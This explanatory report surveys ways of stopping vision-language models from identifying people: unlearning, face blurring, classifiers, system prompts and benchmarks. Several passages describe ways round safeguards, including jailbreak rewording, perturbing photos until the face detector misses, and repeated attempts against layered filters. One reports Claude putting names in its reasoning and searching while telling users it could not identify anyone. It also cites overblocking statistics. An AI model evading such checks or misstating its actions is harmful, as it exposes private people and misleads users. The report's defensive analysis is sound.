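Gradient ascent removed all ten celebrities, so a developer who checked only the forget set would have recorded a perfect score. MMUnlearner changes only the weights that matter most for the people to be forgotten. It stopped the model from producing the three names on its own, but the model still confirmed them for 41% of the photos, and confirmation is enough for anyone who already suspects who is in a picture.

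*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HFRU, which changes only the vision encoder. Its designers reasoned that editing the language model teaches it to avoid a word while the encoder still represents the face. HFRU first trains the encoder on photos with the wrong names. It then uses reinforcement learning to penalize the forbidden name and reward a correct but broader term, such as "animal" for a dog, which discourages the model from inventing a replacement. Retention was nearly perfect and general test scores didn't fall, but the test covers only three celebrities, and the same research group developed the method and ran the comparison. Lin and colleagues also found that further training can bring forgotten names back for most of the methods they tested.

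A model can fail every question about a person's details and still be able to identify them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, built a benchmark around this problem, using 60 invented people with faces, fingerprints, documents and relationships to one another. They tried seven unlearning methods on six models, and MMUnlearner separated the forgotten people from the retained ones most clearly. They did not test HFRU.

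On the largest Qwen model in the study, a version of MMUnlearner that edits only the language side cut correct answers about the five people the model was meant to forget from 99% to 14%, and about everyone else from 100% to 64%. Sun and colleagues then reversed the questions. For facts the model had originally known in both directions, it could now state the fact when given the person only 4% of the time, but could name the person when given the fact 60% of the time. The model would therefore be more useful for identifying someone from an address than for finding a named person's address.

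Removing some information even seemed to strengthen another ability. After the same edit, the model recognised 77.5% of matching pairs, such as two photos of one forgotten person, as belonging together, up from 65%. That is apparently only five more pairs out of 40, and because every pair in the test was a true match, a model that answered yes more often would also have scored higher. The result on reversed questions is stronger evidence that the model still held information about the person.

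### Editing the concept of private information

The third option doesn't need a list of people. Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating Cerberus*, look for the model's general representation of private information and then edit the weights directly, without further training. They feed the language model sentences with and without personal details and record its internal state at each layer, the successive stages of its computation. They subtract the states for one kind of sentence from those for the other and calculate the direction, v, along which the differences vary most. In a chosen set of layers they then change the weights W:

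W_new = W + c · v

The number c sets the strength of the edit. If c is too small, the model behaves as before, and if it is too large, the model starts refusing ordinary requests. For one model, the useful range was roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

In the tests, three models were asked to read addresses, email addresses and phone numbers from images of tables and identity cards. Before the edit the models refused fewer than 2% of these requests, and afterwards they refused 93.3% on average. Refusals of unrelated requests stayed at or below 1.3% in one test and reached 6.5% for one model on ordinary scanned documents. The edit was also more dependable than a safety message in the system prompt, which made two of the three models refuse everything and had little effect on the third.

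Zhang and colleagues counted nonsensical replies as refusals, which probably inflates the results a little. More importantly, the edit makes the model treat personal details as sensitive and decline, so it is a form of refusal, although it needs no training examples of refusing. The model can still read the phone number. In some failures, it ignored the address on an identity card and guessed where the person lived from their name and face. The tests didn't include naming people from their faces, and a direction calculated from sentences about addresses may not prevent that.

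### Why faces are a hard thing to forget

Few other tasks depend on a narrow topic, such as the recipe for a particular poison, so it is easier to remove than the ability to identify people. A model identifies people using features it also needs to describe a face, count the people in a room or tell whether somebody looks upset. A developer who damages those features to prevent identification also loses these everyday uses.

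Ma and colleagues therefore argue that unlearning should remove only the information attached to a face and leave the model able to describe the face itself, because describing a face the user has already seen reveals nothing new. They also compared which parts of the model to edit. The model scored 58 out of 100 for usefulness after they edited the vision encoder and the connector, and 65 after they edited only the language model, though editing only the language model removed slightly less of the targeted information.

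This seems to conflict with the case for editing the encoder, possibly because the methods differ. Ma and colleagues used gradient difference, a crude method, while HFRU rewards the model for still saying something true about the picture. *AIM* (2026), another vision-side method, also reports that the model could still answer questions about what was visible in photos of the people it had forgotten. Editing the encoder may well be the better approach if the training explicitly protects perception. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, neither the vision side nor the language side was consistently the better one to edit, and editing both did not reliably help.

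The number of people to be forgotten is a bigger obstacle. When Ma and colleagues doubled the forget set from 20 people to 40, the model's usefulness fell to as little as 20 out of 100 under methods based on gradient ascent. In 16 of 20 comparisons by Sun and colleagues, more information survived when the model had to forget five people instead of one. A company that wanted its model to identify no one would have to remove many thousands of public figures, and it could not list the private people the model happened to memorise.

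Even a complete list would cover only names the model has learned. The model could still compare two faces, or describe a face in enough detail for someone else to recognise it.

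## What does blurring faces before the model sees them achieve?

The service blurs every face it detects, whether it belongs to a private person or a film star, before the picture reaches the model. The developer therefore does not need a list of the people the model might recognise.

### How blurring works

The service first runs a face detector on the uploaded photo. Microsoft describes this step in its documentation for Content Understanding, an Azure cloud service that extracts information from documents, images, audio and video. The detector returns a bounding box, a rectangle marking the location of each face. Software then obscures the pixels inside each box and sends the altered copy to the model.

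Pixelation obscures a face by dividing the box around it into squares and filling each square with its average colour. A blur filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and averaging over a wider area removes more detail. An opaque box covers the face completely. Google Cloud's video-blurring tool lets customers choose a blur or a black box and apply it to the face alone or to the whole person.

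The choice affects how much the model can still learn. Let x be the original photo, B(x) the altered copy and q the user's question. The model, M, works only from the question and the altered copy:

answer = M(q, B(x))

If photos of two people are identical after blurring or masking, no wording of the question can make the model tell them apart. Covering faces with a black box makes them all look the same, so nothing inside the box can help the model identify someone. A light blur leaves differences between faces, and some of these may be enough to recognise a person.

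A jailbreak is therefore less effective against blurring than against a trained refusal. The reworded instruction that got GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 to name Barack Obama could not have restored his features if software had already blurred them.

### The same models with and without blurring

The clearest comparison comes from a developer's post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* (De Angeli, 2025). De Angeli reported sending images to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini and asking what expression the person had. Both models described the expression when used through OpenAI's own API, but through Azure they commented on posture and other details instead. When De Angeli asked the models on Azure whether the face was blurry, they said it was.

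A Microsoft moderator replied the same day that Azure blurs any face it detects before the image reaches the model, and that Microsoft enforces this for the whole platform and customers could not turn it off. De Angeli's post is one person's report, and chat models sometimes agree with whatever a question suggests, so their answers about blurriness would be weak evidence alone. But the moderator's confirmation makes the explanation fairly secure.

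The blur applied only to images sent through Azure, so developers who wanted the models to see faces could get the same models from OpenAI. Those models had OpenAI's trained refusals, but they apparently still described facial expressions.

The moderator also overstated the protection by saying that blurring ensures the model cannot uniquely identify people. In Microsoft's earlier announcement of the feature, *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure OpenAI Service*, Feyisetan (2023) wrote that blurring prevents identification through the face but that the model may still use other cues, such as a known number on a popular athlete's team jersey.

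Microsoft is less consistent about the drawbacks of blurring. In a July 2025 version of the Content Understanding documentation, it told customers that blurring "shouldn't affect the quality of your completions", meaning the model's answers, but further down it warned that inferences about faces, such as emotion, would not work. Both statements can be true for a customer who processes invoices, but a customer who asks whether people in a photo are smiling gets a much worse answer.

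In July 2023, ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities*, which summarised a New York Times story, reported that Microsoft had added a face-blurring tool to its Bing chatbot to stop it from identifying people in users' photos. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, and blurring must have appealed to Microsoft partly because it could restrict the model without waiting for OpenAI to retrain it.

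OpenAI also used blurring for a while. In September 2023, Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) warned the app's blind users that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out descriptions of them during testing. Many users found this restriction frustrating. By May 2025, according to De Angeli's comparison, OpenAI was letting its models see faces in images sent through its API. It seems to have moved from hiding faces to training models in what they may say about them. Users could then get descriptions of expressions again, but the protection against naming people depended on the models refusing to do so.

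### Does Azure still blur faces?

At least one Azure service, Content Understanding, still blurred faces in images and video by default, according to the June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* for the service. Customers connect it to models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 families, so Microsoft kept the blur when it moved on from the models of 2023.

Some customers can now turn off face blurring. Microsoft's *What is a Content Understanding analyzer?* lists a setting called disableFaceBlurring, which is false by default, and says that face capabilities require registration. In its April 2026 guide to the service's image features, Microsoft told customers to file a support request to disable "face blur for Azure OpenAI models". Either Microsoft changed its policy after May 2025 or the moderator was describing what an ordinary customer could do.

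The April guide's wording suggests that the blur also covered images sent directly to OpenAI's models, as De Angeli's were. It's less certain that this holds for every model Azure offers in late 2026.

According to the same guide, a customer who turns blurring off can ask what someone's facial hair looks like, whether the person is smiling, and which celebrity is in a picture. Microsoft's example of a celebrity is Satya Nadella, its own chief executive. Blurring therefore left the model's underlying ability intact, and approved customers could regain access to it by changing settings, without new training.

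### Faces the detector misses

Blurring protects only the faces that the detector finds. Microsoft's descriptions of the feature don't give a detection rate, so suppose that it is 99% and that the detector is equally likely to miss any face. The chance that the service blurs all n faces in a photo is then 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for five faces. Among 10,000 faces, the detector would miss about 100.

| Detection rate | All 5 faces blurred | All 20 faces blurred | Faces exposed per 10,000 |
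|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 10 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 100 |
| 95% | 77.4% | 35.8% | 500 |

A detector that sounds excellent can therefore leave someone exposed in almost one in five group photos of 20 people. The middle columns assume that misses are independent, which they are not. A detector that misses one face because the room is too dark will probably miss others in the same photo. When misses cluster, fewer photos contain an exposed face, but each of those photos exposes more people. The last column is unaffected, because the expected number of exposed faces depends only on the average detection rate.

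A face that the blurring misses may still be too unclear to identify. Microsoft warns that its video results may be less accurate when a camera is mounted high, points down or has a wide field of view, because faces then have fewer pixels. A detector probably misses more faces in such footage, but those faces would also be harder for the chat model to recognise. A provider should worry more about missing large, clear faces at an unusual angle, or faces partly covered by a hand or a scarf.

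Video gives the detector more chances to fail. According to Microsoft's documentation, the service sends the model around one frame per second, so a one-minute clip of one person yields about 60 frames. With a 99% detection rate and independent misses, the chance of blurring the face in all 60 would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the risk of leaving at least one frame unblurred is lower for a person sitting still, but someone who turns and walks about shows the detector many different views. A provider can blur some of the faces the detector misses by tracking each face from frame to frame and blurring its expected position.

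The provider can also make the detector more sensitive, so that it finds more real faces. But it will then blur more things that only resemble faces, such as statues, dolls or portraits on banknotes. The extra blurring would do little damage to a service whose customers mostly process invoices and product photos, but more to a museum guide app.

These misses are accidental, but a persistent user can try to cause one deliberately by rotating the photo, changing its contrast or covering part of the face, then asking the model whether the face looks blurry. De Angeli asked that question innocently, but an attacker can use the answer to check whether an attempt has worked. If each altered copy had an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who tried 100 copies would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Copies of one photo are far from independent, so this figure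 is only illustrative. An attacker who learns which alterations make the detector miss a face could need far fewer attempts. Even when an unblurred face reaches the model, the attacker gets a name only if the model recognises the face and doesn't refuse to name the person.

### What a blurred face still gives away

There seem to be no published figures for how often GPT-4.1 or its successors can name someone through Azure's blur. The closest evidence is Caldarella and colleagues' finding that pixelating celebrities' faces barely reduced how often models named them. Either the pixelation left enough of the face to recognise, or the models were relying on hair, clothing and setting. Webster and Furon's results support the second explanation for at least one CLIP model trained on blurred faces, which could name hardly anyone from photos cropped tightly to the face. A stronger blur would help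 a provider if models were recognising the face, but would do almost nothing if they were relying on the other cues.

Pixelation can leave enough information to distinguish people, at least in principle. A face 160 pixels wide and 160 high, divided into squares 20 pixels wide, becomes a grid of 64 squares. If each square can have any of 16 levels of brightness, it carries up to 4 bits of information, and the whole grid carries up to 256. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, since 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. Most of the 256 bits don't help identify the person, because neighbouring squares resemble each other and lighting and pose also change the pattern. But the rest may still be enough for software to identify a face that people can't recognise.

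Specialised software could use the detail left in an obscured face by obscuring every photo in a face gallery the same way and looking for a match, without reconstructing the original face. Sharpening software is less reliable for identifying someone, because it fills in missing detail with what is typical of other faces and may produce a convincing face that belongs to no real person.

However, this attack matters less for a chatbot than for published blurred pictures, because the chatbot's user still has the original photo. Anyone prepared to build a matching system would use the clear copy, or upload it to a face search engine such as PimEyes. Blurring at the model's input can stop the chatbot from helping to identify the stranger on the train, but it can't prevent the person who took the photo from identifying them by other means.

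Blurring doesn't necessarily hide the face from the rest of the provider's service either. In the July 2025 version of Content Understanding, Microsoft offered approved customers face grouping for video, which sorts the faces in a clip into sets that seem to show the same person. The language model received blurred frames, while another component compared the faces. Microsoft didn't attach names to the groups, but a privacy review of such a product has to cover every component that handles the original image.

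Blurring only the face also leaves other clues in the picture, including any name printed on a badge or document. A service could mask private text too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, trained a small vision-language model to find such text. The user defines what counts as private, for example names and email addresses but not prices. The model returns a box around each matching piece of text, and software fills the box with the colour of its top-left corner.

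The model scored 0.97 out of 1 for finding names in one set of test images, on a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms. Its boxes overlapped the correct ones by about 91%, which matters because a box that covers half a surname may leave the rest readable. Chen and colleagues made the test images by printing invented details over existing pictures in ordinary computer fonts. A creased badge photographed from the side would probably be harder. They also compared their method with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that scored below 1% for overlap on the same images. A score that low suggests the two systems were doing somewhat different jobs, so the size of the gap means little.

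Blurring works poorly for hiding where a photo was taken. The clues may be in the road markings, the plants or the style of the buildings, and blurring them all would obscure most of the picture.

Voices are easier to remove than faces in one respect, because no detector has to find the sensitive part first. Microsoft's service turns recorded speech into a transcript and labels the speakers Guest1, Guest2 and so on, assigning the labels at random for each conversation. A language model that receives only this transcript has no voice to recognise. But it also can't tell whether a speaker sounded angry, and if one guest calls another by name, the transcript still includes the name.

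## What can classifiers and system prompts around the model catch?

Blurring alters every photo with a face in it, whatever the user wants to know, whereas classifiers check each request or answer. With a classifier, a service can allow a question about a stranger's coat but block one about the stranger's name. A cheaper option is to use a system prompt to instruct the model to make that distinction itself.

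### How a classifier decides

A classifier scores how likely a request or an answer is to break the policy, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A streaming classifier scores the answer in small batches while the model is writing it and cuts it off if the score gets too high, so users don't have to wait for a check of the whole text.

A classifier that checks an answer as it streams is well suited to dangers that take a long time to explain. If it stops weapon-making instructions after the first paragraph, the user has gained little. But a name is only two words long, and the user may have read both before the classifier's score rises. To stop a name, the service would have to hold back each batch of words until the classifier had approved it, which would slightly delay every answer.

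The provider also has to choose the threshold for blocking. In its 2026 notes on the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. A wider margin catches more misuse but stops more innocent users, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider one than earlier models. Anthropic lists identifying people from public sources as low-risk security work and expects to allow many such requests, though its classifiers still block a large fraction of them. Its concern there is hacking rather than the privacy of the person identified.

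### Turning pictures and speech into text

When companies began selling models that could see and hear, they looked for ways to reuse their existing text classifiers. GPT-4V's text-recognition check, for example, extended text moderation to words in uploaded images. OpenAI tested its defences with screenshots of requests that the model should refuse. The model's trained refusals and the refusal system around it together stopped 100% of them, but this figure doesn't show how much the text check contributed.

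The text check examines only words, so it can miss a request to identify a stranger in a photo taken on a train. The photo may contain no relevant text, and the question "Who is this?" looks harmless on its own.

OpenAI did much the same for GPT-4o, running its text classifier over transcripts of what the user and the model say. A transcript leaves out the sound of the voice, so voice imitation needed a separate check. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o had unintentionally answered in a voice resembling the user's. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices, created with voice actors, and added a streaming classifier that checks whether the outgoing audio matches the preset chosen for the conversation. If it doesn't, the service ends the conversation.

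In OpenAI's tests, the voice classifier caught every meaningful deviation (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one English alarm in 25 was false. OpenAI acknowledged that the service ended more non-English conversations than necessary.

The classifier's precision of 0.96 may be lower in daily use, because precision depends on how common the problem is. If half the test clips contained a wrong voice, the classifier must have flagged about 4% of the acceptable clips. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, it would raise about 42 false alarms for every correct one. OpenAI did not publish the mix of clips, so the real ratio could be much better. But anyone building a classifier for a rare kind of misuse has the same problem.

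### Why a name is harder to catch than a voice

The voice classifier only has to check whether the audio matches an approved voice, which it can do without identifying the speaker or using the user's request. To stop the model from naming the speaker in a recording, OpenAI instead relied on training it to refuse.

No similar list would work for names, because whether "That's Maria Lopez" is acceptable depends on how the model got the name:

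| Source of the name | What a classifier has to see |
|---|---|
| The user mentioned her earlier | The conversation |
| She is wearing a name badge | The image |
| The model recognised her face | The conversation and the image, to rule out other sources |

A classifier with access to the image, the question and the answer could follow a fairly simple rule and block any name for a person in the photo that appears in neither the conversation nor the image. It wouldn't have to recognise anyone. Anthropic's old face-blindness rule was similar in that it let Claude discuss a person the user had named.

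An exception for public figures would make the classifier's task much harder. It would have to distinguish public figures from private people, and checking the name alone would not be enough, because a model can misidentify a private person as a celebrity or name someone who shares a celebrity's name. A small classifier can probably recognize fewer faces than the model it monitors. A blanket ban on naming people from their faces is therefore easier to enforce than a rule that protects only private people, even if the latter is better policy.

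Questions of this kind are also common. In a sample of prompts that OpenAI took from GPT-4V's early testers, 20% asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" Few of those users were probably stalkers, so a classifier that reacted to the wording of the question would block many people asking about a painting or a dog.

### Instructions to behave as if face blind

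System prompts are the weakest of these layers because they work only if the model follows them, whereas a classifier can block an answer whatever the model does. In tests where the system message and the user's message conflicted, OpenAI's o3 followed the wrong one about a fifth of the time.

Anthropic's face-blindness rule was unusually thorough for a system prompt. Anthropic included it in all four published versions of the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated July to November 2024. The rule barred Claude from naming people in photos and from mentioning anything it could know only by recognising them. If the user supplied a name, Claude could talk about that person but could not confirm that the photo showed them, so the rule covered face verification as well as identification.

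The published prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) have no such rule. The prompt for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku kept it longer, introducing it with the word "CRITICAL". That prompt also mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Anthropic must have edited the text after that model existed and left the rule in. Perhaps the newer models had learned the behaviour in training, while Haiku still needed the instruction.

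A July 2025 observation fits this explanation. The programmer who tested six models on photos of Obama and others found nothing specifically about privacy in the system prompt for Claude's website. Claude still declined to name Obama on the website, and at first through the API, where Anthropic's published prompt doesn't apply. The refusals therefore probably came from the weights.

A rule's absence from a published prompt is still only weak evidence that the model doesn't receive it. In September 2026, Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, and the model described rules missing from the published text. He concluded that Anthropic leaves crucial portions unpublished. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a Russian-language page that gives the June prompt in English, has no face rule either. But it lists an "image_reminder" among the messages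 that Anthropic may send to Claude when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. The prompt doesn't explain what the reminder contains, so it could be about faces, copyright or something else.

Sending an instruction only when it is needed makes sense, because a long prompt costs money in every conversation and may affect unrelated answers. Anthropic did something similar in late 2024, when it published one prompt for text-only conversations and another, with the face rule, for conversations with images.

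Developers have reported that OpenAI also adds instructions when a request includes an image. In *How to get rid of the "I'm sorry, I can't help with..."*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that GPT-4o refused to identify people whenever part of a person was visible, even though the prompt hadn't asked it to identify anyone. Another user attributed this to about 260 tokens (roughly 200 words) of restrictions that OpenAI was inserting into the system message. OpenAI does not confirm this in the thread. The complaint is believable, but trained refusals could cause the same behaviour, and a developer outside OpenAI can't easily tell which is responsible.

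### The best-tested classifiers

The most thorough public tests of classifiers concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not privacy. Here, they mainly indicate how good a classifier can get when a company spends heavily on it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which paired an input classifier with a streaming output classifier. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. Anthropic used these rules to generate artificial training examples, so it could change a rule and produce new examples without waiting for real misuse. A privacy constitution might allow "What is this man wearing?" and forbid "What is this man's name?"

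According to Anthropic, the first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Further testing had shown that the first system was vulnerable because each classifier checked only one side of the exchange, and an answer could seem harmless without the request. Anthropic's researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50% more computing power than the earlier pair of classifiers.

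They reduced the cost with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The model computes this state anyway as it writes, so reading it costs almost nothing. At each token t (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies the numbers in the internal state, aₜ, by learned weights w and adds a constant b:

probe scoreₜ = w · aₜ + b

Averaging the scores over neighbouring tokens keeps one odd word from setting off an alarm. If the average is high, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier and combines the two results:

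final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. They also paid testers to attack each version. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

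| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Testers' queries | Computing cost relative to the first row | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

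The reduction in extra computing is impressive, and Anthropic puts the final system's figure at roughly 1%. The evidence that this system is also the most robust is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The comparison with the exchange classifier, which had two jailbreaks to the final system's one, is even weaker evidence.

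These were at least adaptive tests, in which people study a particular defence and keep changing their approach until something works. Replaying old attacks is easier, but it makes a new defence look stronger than it is because nobody designed those attacks to beat it. Even paid testers can miss a lot. None of them found a jailbreak that got the system in the third row to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody found such a jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

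A privacy version would probably cost more to run. The weapons probe could keep nearly 95% of traffic away from the larger classifier because few people ask about anything resembling a weapon. If a fifth of image prompts ask what, where or who, the larger classifier might have to examine several times as many exchanges. However, a probe might be able to detect that the model has recognised a face, rather than read a badge, before it writes the name. That would be valuable, but the weapons tests don't show whether it is possible.

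A probe is also hard to place in either the model or the wrapper. It is separate from the weights, so the provider can replace it without retraining the model, but it needs access to the model's internal state. A company that rents a model through an ordinary API can add its own input and output classifiers but can't build a probe.

### False alarms in one subject

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, so it can hide a serious problem for a small group. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Most people using the model to write emails would not have noticed, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% in independent tests affected by the safeguards.

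Anthropic corrected this without changing the model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to allow harmless uses, with advice from outside experts. They generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. A company could do the same if its face classifier kept blocking blind users' requests for descriptions.

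### What a weaker filter must miss

Theoretical computer scientists have a more general objection to filters. A provider wants its filter to be much cheaper than the model, since otherwise it would pay to run two large models on every request. But a filter that uses much less computation than the model will be unable to interpret some requests that the model can. The provider has to let those requests through or block everything the filter can't interpret, including harmless material.

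This argument shows that a weak filter can't be perfect, but not that its gaps are common or easy to find. The argument also applies less strongly to a probe, which uses the results of the large model's own computation. For face identification, a filter's lack of knowledge is probably a bigger problem than its lack of computing power. The request "Who is this?" isn't disguised, but a small filter may be unable to tell whether the woman in the photo is a senator or a neighbour.

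### Several layers, many tries

Providers use several layers of safeguards because each one misses something. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher presented apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals did not disable its separate safeguards. The company also said that its review of recent usage found no sign of anyone getting past those safeguards to dangerous content.

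A second layer can make repeated attempts much less likely to succeed. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of forbidden requests, and each miss is independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If a second, independent layer misses 10%, a request gets past both only 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%.

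That is a large improvement from a rather poor second layer, but it depends on the two layers failing independently. The next table keeps the first layer's miss rate at 2% and varies how often the second layer also misses the requests that the first missed.

| Second layer's miss rate on those requests | Requests that pass both | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 0.2% | 10% |
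| 50% | 1% | 39% |
| 100% | 2% | 64% |

In the last row, the second layer adds nothing, even if it catches 90% of forbidden requests when tested by itself. A provider that measures each layer separately and multiplies the miss rates will therefore tend to overestimate its protection.

In practice, layers often fail together because they have similar training data or rely on the same information. A text classifier and a trained refusal both depend partly on how the user words the question, so an unusually polite or roundabout request may get past both. Cunningham and colleagues found evidence of this in their own system. On attempted jailbreaks, the scores of two ordinary classifiers were more strongly correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two ordinary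 classifiers, although the probe needed far less compute. Blurring and refusal training should likewise complement each other, because a strange camera angle that may defeat the face detector doesn't make the model more likely to name the person.

Repeated tries are not independent either, and here the correlation can help the provider. If a classifier always gives the same photo and question the same score, sending them 50 times works no better than sending them once. The user therefore has to change something each time, and every blocked attempt leaves a record. If the provider closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance of success under the original assumptions falls from 64% to just under 10% with one layer, and to about 1% with two independent ones.

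Such a limit is easier to justify for questions about weapons than for requests to identify faces. Five blocked questions about nerve agents are a good reason to review an account, but someone sorting old family photos could ask "Who is this?" five times in a minute.

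## What happens when clothing, captions, places or web searches give a person away?

A user can identify someone in a photo without asking "Who is this?" and without the model recognising a face. Suppose a user uploads a picture of a woman speaking at a conference. Her badge shows the first name Priya, the banner above the stage shows the event's name, and a slide shows the date. The event's website lists 240 speakers. Eighty of them spoke that day, ten of those spoke on that stage, and only one of the ten is called Priya.

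Together, these details single out one person, and a model with web search can combine them in seconds. None of them is secret, since the organisers published the programme and anyone in the front row could read the badge.

Restrictions on faces do little to hide the speaker's identity here. A blurring step like Azure's would cover the speaker's face but leave the badge, banner and date readable. Refusal training might teach the model to decline when a user asks it to name a face, but this user can ask who spoke on the main stage on 14 May, which is a question about a conference programme. A model that had unlearned every face in its training data could still answer that question.

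A developer could instead forbid the model from naming anyone in a photo by any means. That rule would cover the conference speaker, but it would also stop the model from reading a badge aloud to a blind attendee. The rule is also hard to enforce, because the model has to detect when an innocent-looking search will reveal a person's name.

### A small pilot on Claude

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude refuses to name people in images, and this isn't limited to recognizing them by their faces. In 2026, a user ran an informal pilot on Claude Opus 4.6 with five photos of public figures. Three contained clues besides the face, and two contained almost none. In its visible answers, Claude refused to name four of the five people.

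However, for all three photos with clues, the person's name appeared in the displayed reasoning, a summary of the model's working that users can open. In one case Claude also gave the name in its answer. It sometimes searched the web for details from the photo while telling the user that it could not identify anyone. No name appeared anywhere for the two photos without clues.

The pilot used five photos and no control group, so it can't establish how often this happens. The tester did not try the same person with and without clues, so Claude may have been less familiar with the two people it didn't name. Some of the questions mentioned the person's occupation, which is a clue. Claude may also have recognised a face and then cited the clues as its reason. Still, the pilot shows that a refusal in the answer doesn't guarantee that the name stays hidden.

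### Linking scattered details

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of how well models link separate pieces of information to one individual. It uses 40 invented people, each with a written profile and ten images, including face photos, fingerprints and documents. The simplest questions ask whether two images belong to the same person. Others take several steps. One starts from the examination date on a medical report, and the model has to read the patient's name on the report, find that person's vehicle licence and read the home address from it.

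The benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, so a low score can mean either that the model could not make the link or that it declined to. Sun and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy on only the questions that each model answered:

| Model | Refused | Correct, all questions | Correct, answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
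| Llama 4 (open-weight) | 0% | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL (open-weight) | 1% | 87% | 88% |

OpenAI's models were evidently able to make these links but refused in about two out of five cases. The last column may make them look slightly better than they are, because the questions they refused could have been harder than the ones they answered. The two open-weight models hardly ever refused.

Commercial models also differed. On the chained questions in English, GPT-4o refused 57% of the time and GPT-5 34%, while Claude Sonnet 4 never refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score was almost the same as GPT-5's, but mostly because it got answers wrong. This is odd because the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash did far better, so something about the test may not have suited the Pro model.

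GPT-5 refused more often when it reasoned for longer. Its refusal rate, averaged over English and Chinese, was 30% at low reasoning effort, 50% at medium and 68% at high. Perhaps the extra reasoning gave it more chances to detect that it was assembling a profile of someone. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, which rarely refused anyway, got slightly better at making the links.

These results measure a model's ability to link information the user supplies, not its ability to find more. The user in *MultiPriv* already has the medical report and the vehicle licence, and could read the address in them without help. A stranger with one conference photo would first have to find the conference programme, and the model needs a search tool to do that.

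### From a photo to a place

Working out where someone took a photo requires the same kind of inference from clues, and a location can identify a person if it is their house. In April 2025, people noticed how much better OpenAI's o3 was at this than GPT-4V, which had made city-level guesses. The newer model could reason through the clues in a photo, zoom in on details and search the web. Users turned this into a guessing game, and OpenAI responded with its statement about trained refusals.

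In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this ability on the sort of photo people post of themselves. They took 500 iPhone photos in six parts of California, including staged selfies and views of private homes, then asked each model "Where is it?" and requested an address. For comparison, they gave the task to 268 people who had little experience of locating photos but could search the internet.

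In the table, "answered" is the share of photos for which the model gave an address in the requested form. The median error covers only those photos. The last column is the share of all photos that the model placed within 564 metres of their true location, the distance California's privacy law uses to define precise location.

| | Answered | Median error | Within 564 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37 km | 6% |
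| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 6.1 km | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4, without extended reasoning | 24% | 30 km | 5% |
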